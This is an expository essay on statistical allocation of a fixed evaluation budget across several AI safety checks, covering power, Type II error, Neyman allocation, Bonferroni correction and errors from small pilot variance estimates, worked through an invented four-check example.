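# Dividing a Fixed Evaluation Budget Across Many AI Safety Tests When Variance Estimates Are Unreliable

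## The budget problem and the statistics it needs

A safety evaluation of an AI system measures how often, or how badly, the system does things that its developer or a regulator doesn't want it to do. Evaluators rarely run just one. They may test a language model nearing release separately for helping with crimes, leaking private data, lying to users and taking dangerous actions with its software tools. Each test needs many runs because the model can respond differently to the same prompt, and every run takes money and time. Choosing how many runs to give each test is an allocation problem, which statisticians have studied mostly for A/B tests on websites, field experiments and clinical trials.

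Suppose an evaluator can run 1,800 trials on one model and has four checks to complete. A *check* is one safety test with its own outcome measure and pass mark. A *trial* is one scored execution of the model on one prompt or task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trial in nearly the same way, as one attempt at a task, and gives the variation between runs as the reason for making several attempts. An even split would put 450 trials on each check. Whether that is sensible depends on how noisy each check's scores are and how small an excess of harm each check has to detect.

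### Why the total is fixed

The obvious solution is to run more trials, but this is often impossible, partly because of cost. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, a rollout being one attempt by an AI agent at one task. At that rate of $1.84 per attempt, 1,800 trials would cost about $3,300, which a well-funded laboratory could easily afford. Long tasks can cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one attempt at PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, at about $400 in fees with OpenAI's older o1 model. At that price, 1,800 attempts would cost $720,000, excluding grading. One pass of one agent through eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), but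 a single pass has little statistical power. Hugging Face estimates that running eight passes instead of one would raise the cost of the $40,000 leaderboard to about $320,000.

Deadlines bind even evaluators who have the money. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days rather than weeks with a model before release, and testers often share one rate-limited connection on which they soon hit usage caps. The year before, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) put the longest continuous access for any outside tester at two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind gave testers larger quotas than its customers but still capped their queries. A daily cap multiplied by a number of days is a fixed number of trials,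 whatever the evaluator's bank balance. (Not every developer sets one: the Chinese company Z.ai reported no limit on query rate or volume.)

External evaluators may be getting longer access to models. Until recently, external tests often took place on the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will instead work inside OpenAI for four months. That gives evaluators much more time, but their budget is still limited.

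When a person has to read each output, reviewers' time usually runs out before computing does. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) collected 42,230 responses from five models to people seeking counselling, and their trained clinical reviewers rated 5,324 of them, about one in eight. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) call the cost and time of annotation a major bottleneck and report that practitioners often make do with 10 to 50 test cases, far fewer than the 1,800 considered here.

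Online platforms face the same problem, with users in place of trials. Yang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation*, consider a firm that must divide a fixed pool of users among many simultaneous A/B tests, because overlapping tests on one user would muddle the results and product decisions have deadlines. Their evidence is proofs and simulations for that setting. Applying their results to AI checks rests on the argument that the mathematics needs a fixed total, a noisy score and independent trials, regardless of whether a user or a model produced the score.

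### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

Suppose each trial of a check yields a harm score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst the scoring rules allow). The model's true mean, μ, is the value its average score would approach as the number of trials grew. The *threshold*, θ, is the highest acceptable value of μ. The evaluator estimates μ from the average score over n trials, which will be somewhat above or below μ by chance.

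So the check can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm*, or Type I error, is a flag on a model whose true mean is acceptable. A *miss*, or Type II error, is a failure to flag a model whose true mean is well over the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) draws the same parallel for software that monitors a model's output as it appears, which may raise an alarm over safe text or fail to raise one over unsafe text.

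The *significance level*, α, is the highest false-alarm probability that the evaluator will tolerate, commonly 5%. *Power* is one minus the probability of a miss. In a standard test, the cut-off for flagging fixes α in advance, but power still depends on the number of trials. The split matters because taking trials away from a check raises its miss rate without changing its false-alarm rate, and nobody can see this from the result.

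To define "well over the threshold", the evaluator chooses a *design gap*, Δ, the smallest excess over the threshold that the check must be able to detect. The gap is needed because distinguishing a model barely above the threshold from one exactly on it would take an impractically large number of trials. Yang and colleagues note that firms often set Δ at the smallest improvement that would repay the cost of a change. The counterpart in safety testing is the smallest excess of harm that would change the release decision. Firms with too little traffic sometimes set Δ at the smallest effect they can detect with it. Copying this practice is risky because a gap chosen to suit the budget can make a weak check look strong. However Δ is chosen, a model that exceeds the threshold by less than Δ passes the check more often than the stated miss probability, and by definition this does not count as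 a miss.

The remaining quantity is the noise in the scores. The *standard deviation*, σ, measures how far single scores typically fall from their mean, and its square is the *variance*. If nearly every response to a check scores close to 0.1, σ is small and a few dozen trials are enough to estimate the mean precisely. σ is large when many responses score 0 and many score 1, though it can't exceed 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1.

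### The probability of a miss

The average of n independent trials has a standard deviation of σ/√n, called the standard error, where σ is the standard deviation of a single trial. With enough trials, the average is also approximately normally distributed, even when single scores are not.

Among acceptable models, one exactly on the threshold is the most likely to cause a false alarm. To hold the false alarm rate at α in that case, the check should flag the model only when the average exceeds θ by more than z standard errors, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 for α = 5%). This is the one-sided z-test, called "one-sided" because only an excess of harm counts against the model.

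Next move the model up to θ + Δ. Its averages now centre on θ + Δ, but the cut-off has stayed at θ + zσ/√n, and a miss happens whenever the average lands at or below it. To find how often, measure the distance from the new centre to the cut-off in standard errors. That distance is (zσ/√n − Δ) divided by σ/√n, which simplifies to z − Δ√n/σ. Hence

**miss probability = Φ(z − Δ√n/σ)**

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out at or below x.

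Suppose σ is 0.40, Δ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.25 and n is 400 trials. The standard error is 0.40/20 = 0.02, so the check flags any average above 0.25 + 1.645 × 0.02, or about 0.283. A model with a true mean of 0.30 lies 2.5 standard errors above the threshold, so the check misses it with probability Φ(1.645 − 2.5) = Φ(−0.855), or about 0.20.

The miss probability depends on the ratio of σ to Δ relative to the square root of n, not on the threshold itself, so keeping it constant requires trials in proportion to (σ/Δ)². This quantity is the *difficulty index*, a. Halving the gap Δ quadruples it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows the same pattern for benchmark scores. At 80% power, detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about 9 full runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36.

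A split that ignores how many trials each check needs can leave a check with almost no chance of detecting what it tests for. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychology experiments, devotes 40 trials to moral dilemmas, but only six of them test whether the agent favours people who obey the law. If the agent's preference were as strong as in the reference data (0.68, where 0.5 is chance), detecting it with 80% power would take about 50 trials, more than the benchmark devotes to all its moral dilemmas.

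The formula assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs on one prompt may not be. It also uses a normal approximation, which is less reliable for very rare failures, and assumes that the evaluator knows σ. When σ is unknown, the textbook remedy is to estimate it from the same trials and use the t-distribution instead of the normal. Yang and colleagues formulate the allocation problem this way but don't pursue it, because the computation becomes heavy when there are many tests. This makes little difference with hundreds of trials per check, since the t-test and the normal-based test then give nearly the same results. An unknown σ causes problems earlier, when the evaluator has to decide how many trials each check will get.

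### Which way the null hypothesis points

The *null hypothesis* is the claim a tester keeps unless the data are strong evidence against it. In the z-test above, the null is that the model is acceptable (μ ≤ θ). Yang and colleagues use this form for product experiments, where μ is a benefit, rejecting the null is a discovery, and a miss (failing to reject a false null) means losing a good idea. When μ measures harm instead, a miss means passing an unsafe model.

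*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerated level, and a model is certified only if the test rejects this. A Type I error now means certifying an unsafe model, and the method keeps the probability of that error below a chosen limit. A Type II error means failing to certify a safe model, which is more likely when power is low.

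When the null is "unacceptable", the probability of wrongly withholding approval from a model whose true mean lies Δ *below* the threshold is again Φ(z − Δ√n/σ), so with the same σ and Δ a good split under one null is a good split under the other. The choice of null determines which error becomes likely when there are few trials. As n approaches zero, the formula approaches Φ(z), which is 95% at the usual significance level. A test with hardly any trials therefore passes about 95% of models that exceed the threshold by Δ if the null is "acceptable", and rejects about 95% of safe models that fall below it by Δ if the null is "unacceptable". That seems a good reason to prefer the "unacceptable" null where the harm is severe, since the developer can then get approval only by allowing enough testing. However, a safe model close to the threshold may wait a very long time for approval.

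Zhou and colleagues test for both failure and robustness, using two null hypotheses. The first is that the model has no failure mode, meaning no sizeable group of inputs on which it performs below target. The second is that the auditor's search will eventually find a failure mode. Rejecting the first shows that the model is not robust. Rejecting the second shows only that the model survived this particular search, which amounts to general robustness only if the search was strong enough to find any failure mode that existed.

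From here on, the null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, except where the reversed form is named. A miss is an unsafe model that passes.

### Four checks and 1,800 trials

The evaluator's four checks measure harmful compliance (the model carries out a harmful request), data leakage (it reveals private information), dishonesty, and unsafe agent actions (it does something dangerous with its tools). All four score each trial from 0 to 1. The example and its numbers are invented.

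| Check | Standard deviation σ | Design gap Δ | Difficulty index a = (σ/Δ)² | Trials for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.40 | 0.05 | 64 | 549 |
| Data leakage | 0.20 | 0.02 | 100 | 857 |
| Dishonesty | 0.30 | 0.05 | 36 | 309 |
| Unsafe agent actions | 0.45 | 0.09 | 25 | 215 |

The last column comes from solving the miss formula for n. At a 5% significance level, a miss probability of 10% requires (1.645 + 1.282)² × a trials, or about 8.56 times the difficulty index. The four figures add up to 1,930 trials, 130 more than the evaluator has, so at least one check must have a miss probability above 10%.

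The data leakage check needs the most trials even though its scores vary least, because its design gap is so small. The check for unsafe agent actions has the noisiest scores but needs the fewest trials. An even split of 450 trials each would give the agent check more than twice as many as it needs for 90% power, and the leakage check only a little more than half of what it needs.

Dividing the trials in proportion to the difficulty indices would fix this, but the indices depend on σ. The evaluator can choose Δ before seeing any outputs, whereas σ depends on the model and the prompts and is unknown for a new model. The usual solution is a *pilot*, a small first batch of trials from which the evaluator estimates each check's σ before dividing up the *main phase*. According to Yang and colleagues, pilots have about 15 to 150 participants in clinical trials and up to several thousand at large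 technology companies. An evaluator with 1,800 trials in all is much closer to the clinical case. An estimate from so few scores can be badly wrong, and a split based on it then takes trials from the check that needed them. The evaluator therefore has to work out how wrong the estimates are likely to be and how many misses the errors will cause.

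## Choosing an objective and computing the split when variances are known

The harm done by a wrong estimate of σ depends on what the evaluator wants from the split. This goal is easiest to choose if we first assume that the evaluator knows every σ exactly.

Even when the variances are known, the best split depends on the objective. The aim with one test is to maximise power, but there is no standard aim with several, as Heller, Krieger and Rosset (2021) point out in *Optimal multiple testing and design in clinical trials*. A researcher might maximise the chance of at least one correct detection, the average number of correct detections, or the lowest power across all the situations that matter.

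Maximising the chance of at least one detection can put the whole budget into a single test. Heller and colleagues prove that when two hypotheses share a fixed number of patients and both effects are real, this chance is highest if every patient goes to the same test. An evaluator who applied this objective would run only the easiest check, assuming that an unsafe model is unsafe in every way. If that check covered tool use, a model that handled its tools well but helped with crimes would pass.

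Yang and colleagues instead minimise the highest miss probability across the tests, so that none is much weaker than the rest. They had product experiments in mind, but the argument carries over well to safety because the evaluator doesn't know beforehand which test a model will fail. High power on three tests doesn't help if the problem lies in the fourth. The split that achieves this aim is the *power-optimal split*.

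### Deriving the power-optimal split

Since the difficulty index a is (σ/Δ)², the miss formula becomes Φ(z − √(n/a)). For a given z, the miss probability depends only on n/a, the number of trials per unit of difficulty. The check with the lowest n/a has the highest miss probability, so the evaluator should make the lowest n/a as high as possible.

There is a ceiling on how high it can go. If every check has at least r trials per unit of difficulty, the checks together need at least r times the sum of the indices. With N trials in all and indices that add up to A, r can't exceed N/A. Giving every check exactly N/A trials per unit of difficulty reaches that ceiling:

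**trials for a check = N × a / A**

**miss probability on every check = Φ(z − √(N/A))**

Moving trials away from any check would push its miss probability above the common level, so no other split does as well.

In the example, the difficulty indices are 64, 100, 36 and 25, which add up to 225. Dividing 1,800 trials by 225 gives 8 trials per unit of difficulty, so harmful compliance gets 512 trials, data leakage 800, dishonesty 288 and unsafe agent actions 200. The miss probability on each test is Φ(1.645 − √8), or about 0.12, so each test has about 88% power.

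An even split of 450 trials each lowers power on the leakage check to 68%, so nearly a third of models whose leakage exceeds the acceptable level by the design gap would pass. It also raises power on the agent check from 88% to more than 99%, but that gain doesn't make up for the loss if the aim is to have no weak check.

### Splits that minimise estimation error

Much of the literature on allocation aims instead to estimate every mean accurately. The expected squared error of an average over n trials is σ²/n. The evaluator minimizes the largest of these errors by allocating trials in proportion to σ², which makes the errors equal. This allocation does not depend on the design gap.

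In the example, this would leave the leakage check with only 146 trials and 33% power, so two out of three models at the design gap would pass. Every average would have a standard error of about 0.0165. That is more than precise enough for unsafe agent actions, where the design gap is 0.09. For leakage, the gap is 0.02, or only 1.2 standard errors, but the check flags a model only when its average is at least 1.645 standard errors over the threshold.

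Yang and colleagues argue that screening many ideas calls for power, and that error-minimising splits become appropriate later, when a firm wants to know how large a surviving effect is. In safety testing, the later stage would be measuring how bad a problem is after a check has flagged it. In *Power-optimal allocation in multi-arm cluster randomized trials*, Wani and Singh (2026) also argue that a trial meant mainly for hypothesis testing needs a criterion based on power. Their trials assign whole villages or schools to treatments and run one joint test of whether the treatments differ. They found that a design tuned to one assumed pattern of effects can put most or all of the villages into a few treatment groups, and performs badly if the assumption is wrong. Their remedy is again to maximise the minimum power, in their case over a range of possible effects.

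To see how much the choice of goal matters, Yang and colleagues simulated 50 experiments with a shared pool of users, redrawing the standard deviations and design gaps 1,000 times. With 80,000 users, the worst miss probability was nearly 0.75 under the σ² split and about 0.10 under the power-optimal split. With 200,000 users the difference was still about 0.60.

I would not expect savings on that scale in every set of checks.

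The design gaps ranged from 0.01 to 1 and the standard deviations from 0.5 to 2, so a difficulty index could be as low as 0.25 or as high as 40,000. If the gaps were spread evenly over their range, the smallest of 50 would typically be about 0.03. At a mid-range σ of 1.25, a gap of 0.03 gives an index of about 1,700, compared with about 6 for a gap of 0.5. A few very hard experiments therefore determine the worst case, and a split that ignores gaps gives them far too few users. If all the gaps were equal, the two splits would be identical. In the four-check example, the gaps differ by a factor of 4.5, and ignoring that difference lowers the leakage check's power by 55 percentage points.

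### Neyman allocation

The best-known allocation rule gives each group trials in proportion to its standard deviation σ rather than its variance σ². This minimises the variance of a sum or difference of averages, such as a treatment group's average minus a control group's. According to *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023), the rule goes back to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who took the standard deviations as given.

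The variance of a sum of independent averages is the sum of the σ²/n terms. Adding one trial to a check that already has n lowers its term by σ²/[n(n + 1)]. *TS-Neyman* (2026) uses this formula to assign trials one at a time. At the best split, an extra trial must lower the variance by about the same amount on every check, because otherwise moving a trial from one check to another would reduce the total. So σ²/n² is equal across checks, and n is proportional to σ. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same rule with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for optimising under a fixed total.

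Neyman allocation suits an evaluator who wants one overall figure, such as a model's failure rate across several kinds of prompt. (If some kinds are more common than others, the evaluator multiplies each σ by that kind's share of prompts.) Neyman allocation is less suitable when each check needs its own pass-or-flag decision, because high precision on one check then cannot make up for low precision on another.

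| Split | Harmful compliance | Data leakage | Dishonesty | Unsafe agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-optimal (σ²/Δ²) | 512 trials, 88% power | 800 trials, 88% | 288 trials, 88% | 200 trials, 88% |
| Even | 450 trials, 84% | 450 trials, 68% | 450 trials, 97% | 450 trials, over 99% |
| Neyman (σ) | 533 trials, 89% | 267 trials, 50% | 400 trials, 95% | 600 trials, over 99% |
| Equal estimation error (σ²) | 585 trials, 92% | 146 trials, 33% | 329 trials, 92% | 740 trials, over 99% |

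Both rules based on σ alone adjust for noise but ignore the design gap, and they do worse on leakage than an even split does.

The choice of objective sometimes makes little difference. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, reanalysed an experiment in which 96 Californian lawyers received emails from supposed clients whose race, gender and income varied. They compared criteria for dividing lawyers among the eight versions of the email. Minimising the total variance of the estimated effects gives group sizes proportional to σ, while a criterion based on joint uncertainty about all the effects gives equal groups. Under either criterion, a follow-up study would need about 768 lawyers for an 80% chance of detecting all three of the largest effects. The variances in the eight groups ranged only from 0.15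 to 0.27, so an unequal split could gain little.

### When some trials cost more

So far every trial has used the same amount of the budget. Now suppose that one trial of the agent check uses as much as ten trials of any other check, because the agent works through a long task, and that the budget covers 1,800 ordinary trials.

The power-optimal split keeps the same ratios, and only the total number of trials changes. The worst check is still the one with the fewest trials per unit of difficulty, and cheap trials on other checks do not help it. Each check gets B × a divided by the sum of c × a over all checks, where B is the budget, a is the check's difficulty and c is the cost of one of its trials. In the example that sum is 64 + 100 + 36 + 250 = 450, so every check gets 4 trials per unit of difficulty instead of 8. The trial counts halve to 256, 400, 144 and 100, and power falls to 64%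 on every check.

Neyman allocation shifts towards cheaper trials. The variance saved per unit of money, σ²/(c × n²), must now be equal across checks, so n is proportional to σ/√c. Hait (2026) describes this rule as standard theory in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, where the groups can be languages, tasks or safety categories. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) derives it for databases in which some records take longer to fetch. In the example, the agent check would go from 600 trials, the most of any check, to about 110, the fewest.

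Cost therefore matters to the power-optimal split mainly when the evaluator decides which checks to run. The agent check's 100 trials now use 56% of the budget. Without that check, power on the other three would be 91%.

### One very hard check

A check with a very high difficulty index causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the evaluator adds a fifth check, for manipulation of users, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a design gap of 0.005, which give it an index of 2,500. All trials again cost the same.

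The power-optimal split now gives manipulation, the new check, 1,651 of the 1,800 trials (92%) and leaves 149 for the other four checks together. This lowers power on the original four from 88% to 20% and raises it on manipulation from 5% to only 20%. Even all 1,800 trials would give manipulation only 21% power, and reaching 88% would take 20,000.

Tao, Blanco and colleagues raise this objection in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (2019). In a thresholding bandit, a learner with a fixed number of samples must decide which of several unknown averages lie above a threshold, which is close to the evaluator's problem. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) sought the highest probability of sorting all the averages correctly, up to a chosen precision. Tao and colleagues argue that if a few averages lie extremely close to the threshold, every method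 will almost certainly get at least one wrong, so this goal doesn't distinguish good methods from bad ones. They minimise the expected number of errors instead. When the distances to the threshold are known, their solution gives no samples to averages that are too close to it.

The table shows what this and other responses would do to the five checks.

| Response | Power on the original four checks | Power on manipulation |
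|---|---|---|
| Keep the power-optimal split | 20% | 20% |
| Minimise the expected number of misses | 81% to 96% | 5% |
| The same, with a manipulation miss counted five times | 77% to 95% | 8% |
| Widen the manipulation gap to 0.02 | 70% | 70%, for an excess of 0.02 |
| Drop the manipulation check | 88% | Not tested |

Minimising expected misses protects the four feasible checks but gives the manipulation check only about four trials. This effectively drops the check while still listing it as done, so a "no flag" result would mislead readers. The method also leaves leakage, the hardest of the original checks, at 81%.

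*Severity weights* let the evaluator count some misses more heavily. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used a similar approach, scoring failures of an airline booking agent from 1 (a failed lookup) to 5 (a failed action that can't be undone). It replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o. With a budget of 50 trials, its method found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that perfect foresight could have found, while uniform testing found 25%. This is strong evidence for using weights to collect serious failures, but weaker evidence for using them in threshold checks. The paper's score rises each time the same scenario fails again, so it is little help in judging whether a mean harm score is acceptable. Weights also can't raise power beyond what the budget allows. Giving manipulation five times the weight moves about 130 trials to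 it but raises its power by only three points. The evaluator can already express severity through the design gap, by setting a smaller Δ where a small excess of harm matters more.

Widening the gap from 0.005 to 0.02 is far more effective, cutting the manipulation index from 2,500 to 156. However, it weakens the claim, since the check may now pass many models that exceed the threshold by 0.01. The wider gap is justified only if 0.005 was stricter than the release decision required.

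A better way to widen the gap is to redesign the test so that safe and unsafe models behave more differently on it. Kaur (2026) gives an illustrative case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, where a procedure draws out harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean run of that procedure gives as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 responses. Kaur also argues that when a harm is rare enough, no benchmark of feasible size can show that a model is safe, and evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence. This supports openly dropping a check that nobody can redesign.

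A *minimum power* rule makes the decision less arbitrary. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement among human annotators, draws a conclusion from a test only if its power is at least 80%, and otherwise reports the estimate with its interval. For the evaluator, 80% power requires about 6.18 trials per unit of the difficulty index, so 1,800 trials can support checks whose indices add up to about 291. The original four add up to 225, which leaves room for one more check with an index of up to 66. Manipulation has an index of 2,500, far above that limit. The evaluator can still run a few trials of it for information, report the wide interval and make no claim that the model passed.

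This seems the best fix for safety testing. The worst-check objective works well among checks that the budget can support, and fails only when the evaluator also uses it to select those checks.

### False alarms when many checks run at once

All these figures allow each check a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a model sits exactly on all four thresholds and the checks err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm, called the *familywise error rate*, is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Heller and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends controlling this rate in clinical trials that test several outcomes.

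The simplest control is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, and z rises from 1.645 to 2.241. The power-optimal split doesn't change, because z is the same for every check. However, power falls from 88% to 72%, and restoring it to 88% would take about 2,640 trials, 47% more than the evaluator has. Under an even split, power on the leakage check would fall to 45%.

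Correcting for more tests requires a larger sample. For the lawyer experiment, Pashley and colleagues calculate that correcting for seven effects raises the required sample from 768 to 1,152. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that correcting for 40 comparisons between language models multiplies the required sample by about 2.11.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni with somewhat more power. It ranks the checks by strength of evidence, holds only the strongest result to the full Bonferroni standard, and relaxes the standard for each result after that. In an audit of language models for bias, *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found that the two methods flagged almost the same cases. In A/B tests, *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) found that Holm raised the share of product changes approved from 23.1% to 27.7%, but only when the correction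 covered just the measures that define success. An evaluator should still plan with the Bonferroni figure, because when a model fails only one check, the evidence of that failure usually has to meet the full standard.

The evaluator can also divide the 5% unequally. *Weighted Hypothesis Testing* shows how to choose the shares that maximise average power. In the four-check example, making each check's share proportional to its difficulty index, and adjusting the trials to match, would raise power on every check only slightly, from 72% to about 74%, and the rule is harder to explain than an equal split.

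Whether to correct depends on what happens after a flag. Pashley and colleagues cite the view that uncorrected tests are preferable in screening because they are more powerful. If a flag only leads to more testing, it is reasonable to accept a 19% chance of some unnecessary work in exchange for 88% power instead of 72%. If any flag blocks a release, the developer can fairly ask for the correction, and the evaluator needs a larger budget to keep misses down.

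The correction is unnecessary under the reversed null hypothesis, where the evaluator presumes the model unacceptable and approves it only if every check rejects that presumption. An unsafe model exceeds at least one threshold and passes that check at most 5% of the time, so it is approved at most 5% of the time. Hait applies this long-established result, the *intersection–union* principle, to comparisons that must hold for several target populations. But a safe model must also pass every check, which lowers its chance of approval. With 88% power on each of four independent checks, a model that is below every threshold by the full design gap is approved only about 60% of the time.

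## How a small pilot distorts the split

The simplest way to use a pilot is to put its variance estimates into the formula for the power-optimal split as if they were the true variances. This gives the *plug-in split*. A pilot with ten trials on each of the four checks uses only 40 trials, about 2% of the budget, but errors in its variance estimates can put hundreds of trials on the wrong checks.

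### How far off one estimate can be

The *sample variance*, S², is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their average, divided by one less than the number of scores. If the m pilot scores are independent and come from a normal distribution, then

**S²/σ² = χ²/(m − 1)**

where χ² is a *chi-squared* variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom, meaning the sum of m − 1 squared, independent standard normal values. Squares can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so the distribution has a long tail on the right. The average of S² is exactly σ². A few very high estimates hold that average up, though, and more than half of all estimates lie below it.

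| Pilot trials per check | Chance that S² is too low | S²/σ² in 90% of pilots | Ratio of two estimates in 90% of pilots, if the true variances are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 0.37 to 1.88 | 0.31 to 3.18 |
| 20 | 54% | 0.53 to 1.59 | 0.46 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 53% | 0.69 to 1.35 | 0.62 to 1.61 |
| 100 | 52% | 0.78 to 1.24 | 0.72 to 1.39 |

Yang and colleagues build their model on this distribution, but they make the common mistake of describing the sample standard deviation S as unbiased. The sample variance S² is unbiased, but its square root is too low on average. Suppose S² were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 when the true variance is 1. The two values average 1, but their square roots, 0.71 and 1.22, average only 0.97. For ten normal scores, S also averages about 97% of the true standard deviation σ. The mistake doesn't affect Yang and colleagues' results, which depend on the distribution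 of the variance.

The bias in a pilot's estimate of the standard deviation is a small problem compared with the spread of the estimates. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a study of pilots for clinical trials, simulated 10,000 pilots of each size with a true standard deviation of 1. With more than 50 participants, the average estimate was less than 0.005 too low, but individual estimates still varied considerably. Teare, Hayman and colleagues (2013), in *Sample size requirements for pilot randomised controlled trials with continuous outcomes*, report that even a pilot of 70 people can give only about 50% confidence that the main trial will have the power it needs. This is roughly what we would expect from the skew, since an estimate that is too low makes the main trial too small.

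### Why only the ratios matter

Let q be a check's estimated variance divided by its true variance. The plug-in split gives each check N × (q × a) / Σ(q × a) trials, where the sum is over all the checks. This misallocates trials only when q differs between checks. If every estimate were half the true variance, the halves would cancel and the split would be right.

With two checks, the first gets N/(a₁ + a₂ × q₂/q₁) trials per unit of difficulty, so the pilot affects the split only through q₂/q₁. Each q is a variance estimate divided by its true value, and the two estimates are independent, so their ratio follows an F distribution. With ten pilot trials per check, the ratio lies between about 0.31 and 3.2 in 90% of pilots.

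Suppose two checks are identical, so the ideal split is even, requires no pilot, and gives each check 88% power. At either end of that 90% range, the plug-in split gives one check 24% of the trials and the other 76%, and power on the first falls to 62%. One pilot in ten produces a split more lopsided than this.

Neyman allocation is less sensitive to pilot errors than the power-optimal split because it uses standard deviations instead of variances. Taking square roots narrows the range of the ratio to between 0.56 and 1.78, so the same two checks would get 36% and 64% of the trials.

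### A distorted pilot for the four checks

In the four-check example, the true difficulty index for data leakage is 100. Suppose the pilot estimate of its variance falls at the 5th percentile, which is 37% of the true value, while the other three estimates are exact. The evaluator then calculates an index of about 37 for leakage and a total of 162 instead of 225. Leakage gets 411 trials instead of 800, and its power drops from 88% to 65%. An even split, which ignores the pilot, would have given it 68% power.

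The table shows this case and three others, calculated as if all 1,800 trials were available for the main phase. Subtracting the 40 pilot trials would lower the figures by about a point at most.

| Error in the pilot (other estimates exact) | Power on the misjudged check | Power on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Leakage variance at its 5th percentile | 65% | 95% |
| Leakage variance at its 95th percentile | 95% | 77% |
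| Agent variance at its 5th percentile | 55% | 90% |
| Agent variance at its 95th percentile | 98% | 85% |

Underestimates do more harm to the weakest check than overestimates do, because an underestimate takes trials from one check while an overestimate spreads the loss over three. An underestimate hurts the agent check, the easiest of the four, more than it hurts leakage. Lowering leakage's large index also lowers the total noticeably, so every remaining unit of difficulty gets more trials, including leakage's own. The agent check makes up only a ninth of the total difficulty, so this effect offsets much less of its loss.

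Errors of this size aren't rare. In about 19% of pilots, at least one of the four estimates falls below its own 5th percentile. All four reach or exceed their true values in only about 4% of pilots.

With ten pilot trials per check, an even split would give the weakest check more power than the plug-in split in about 8% of pilots if only the leakage estimate is wrong, and in about 15% if only the agent estimate is wrong. In a real pilot all four estimates are wrong at once, and a rough calculation puts the chance somewhat above 40%. The plug-in split is therefore only slightly more likely than not to beat the even split, even though the true indices differ by a factor of four. Larger pilots help. With 20, 50 and 100 trials per check, a leakage estimate at its 5th percentile leaves that check with 75%, 81% and 84% power, respectively.

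### When an even split does better

Economists have studied the same problem in field experiments with a treatment group and a control group. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2024) compares an even split with plug-in Neyman allocation, which uses standard deviations estimated from a pilot.

In earlier theory, the pilot grew along with the main experiment, so the estimation error disappeared in the limit. Cai and Rafi instead hold the pilot at a fixed size while the main experiment grows without bound. Each group's average then becomes more precise, but the split never improves, because it still depends on the same few pilot scores. The variance of the estimated treatment effect becomes an average over all the splits the pilot might have produced. It is always higher than under the true Neyman split, and sometimes higher than under an even split.

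An even split is better than one based on a small pilot when the two groups' standard deviations are similar, because an unequal split then has little to offer and the pilot's errors still move the split away from even. With a pilot of 20 people, ten in each group, and normal outcomes, the even split is better whenever one group's standard deviation is between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other's. *How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain why the even split does so well. If one standard deviation is r times the other, an even split needs 2(1 + r²)/(1 + r)² times as many participants as the ideal split. That is 4% more for r = 1.5, 11% more for r = 2 and 25% more for r = 3, and always less than twice as many.

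The other influence is *kurtosis*, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. It equals 3 for a normal distribution. When kurtosis is high, a small pilot often misses the extreme values and greatly underestimates the variance. If it happens to include one, it greatly overestimates the variance. Cai and Rafi's simulations show that the range in which the even split does better widens quickly as kurtosis rises.

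| Outcomes | Extra error from plug-in when the true standard deviations are equal, pilot of 20 | The same, pilot of 50 | Ratios of standard deviations for which the even split wins, pilot of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.81 to 1.23 |
| Skewed (chi-squared, one degree of freedom) | 17% | 6.4% | 0.64 to 1.61 |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, shape 3) | 26% | 13% | 0.50 to 2.15 |

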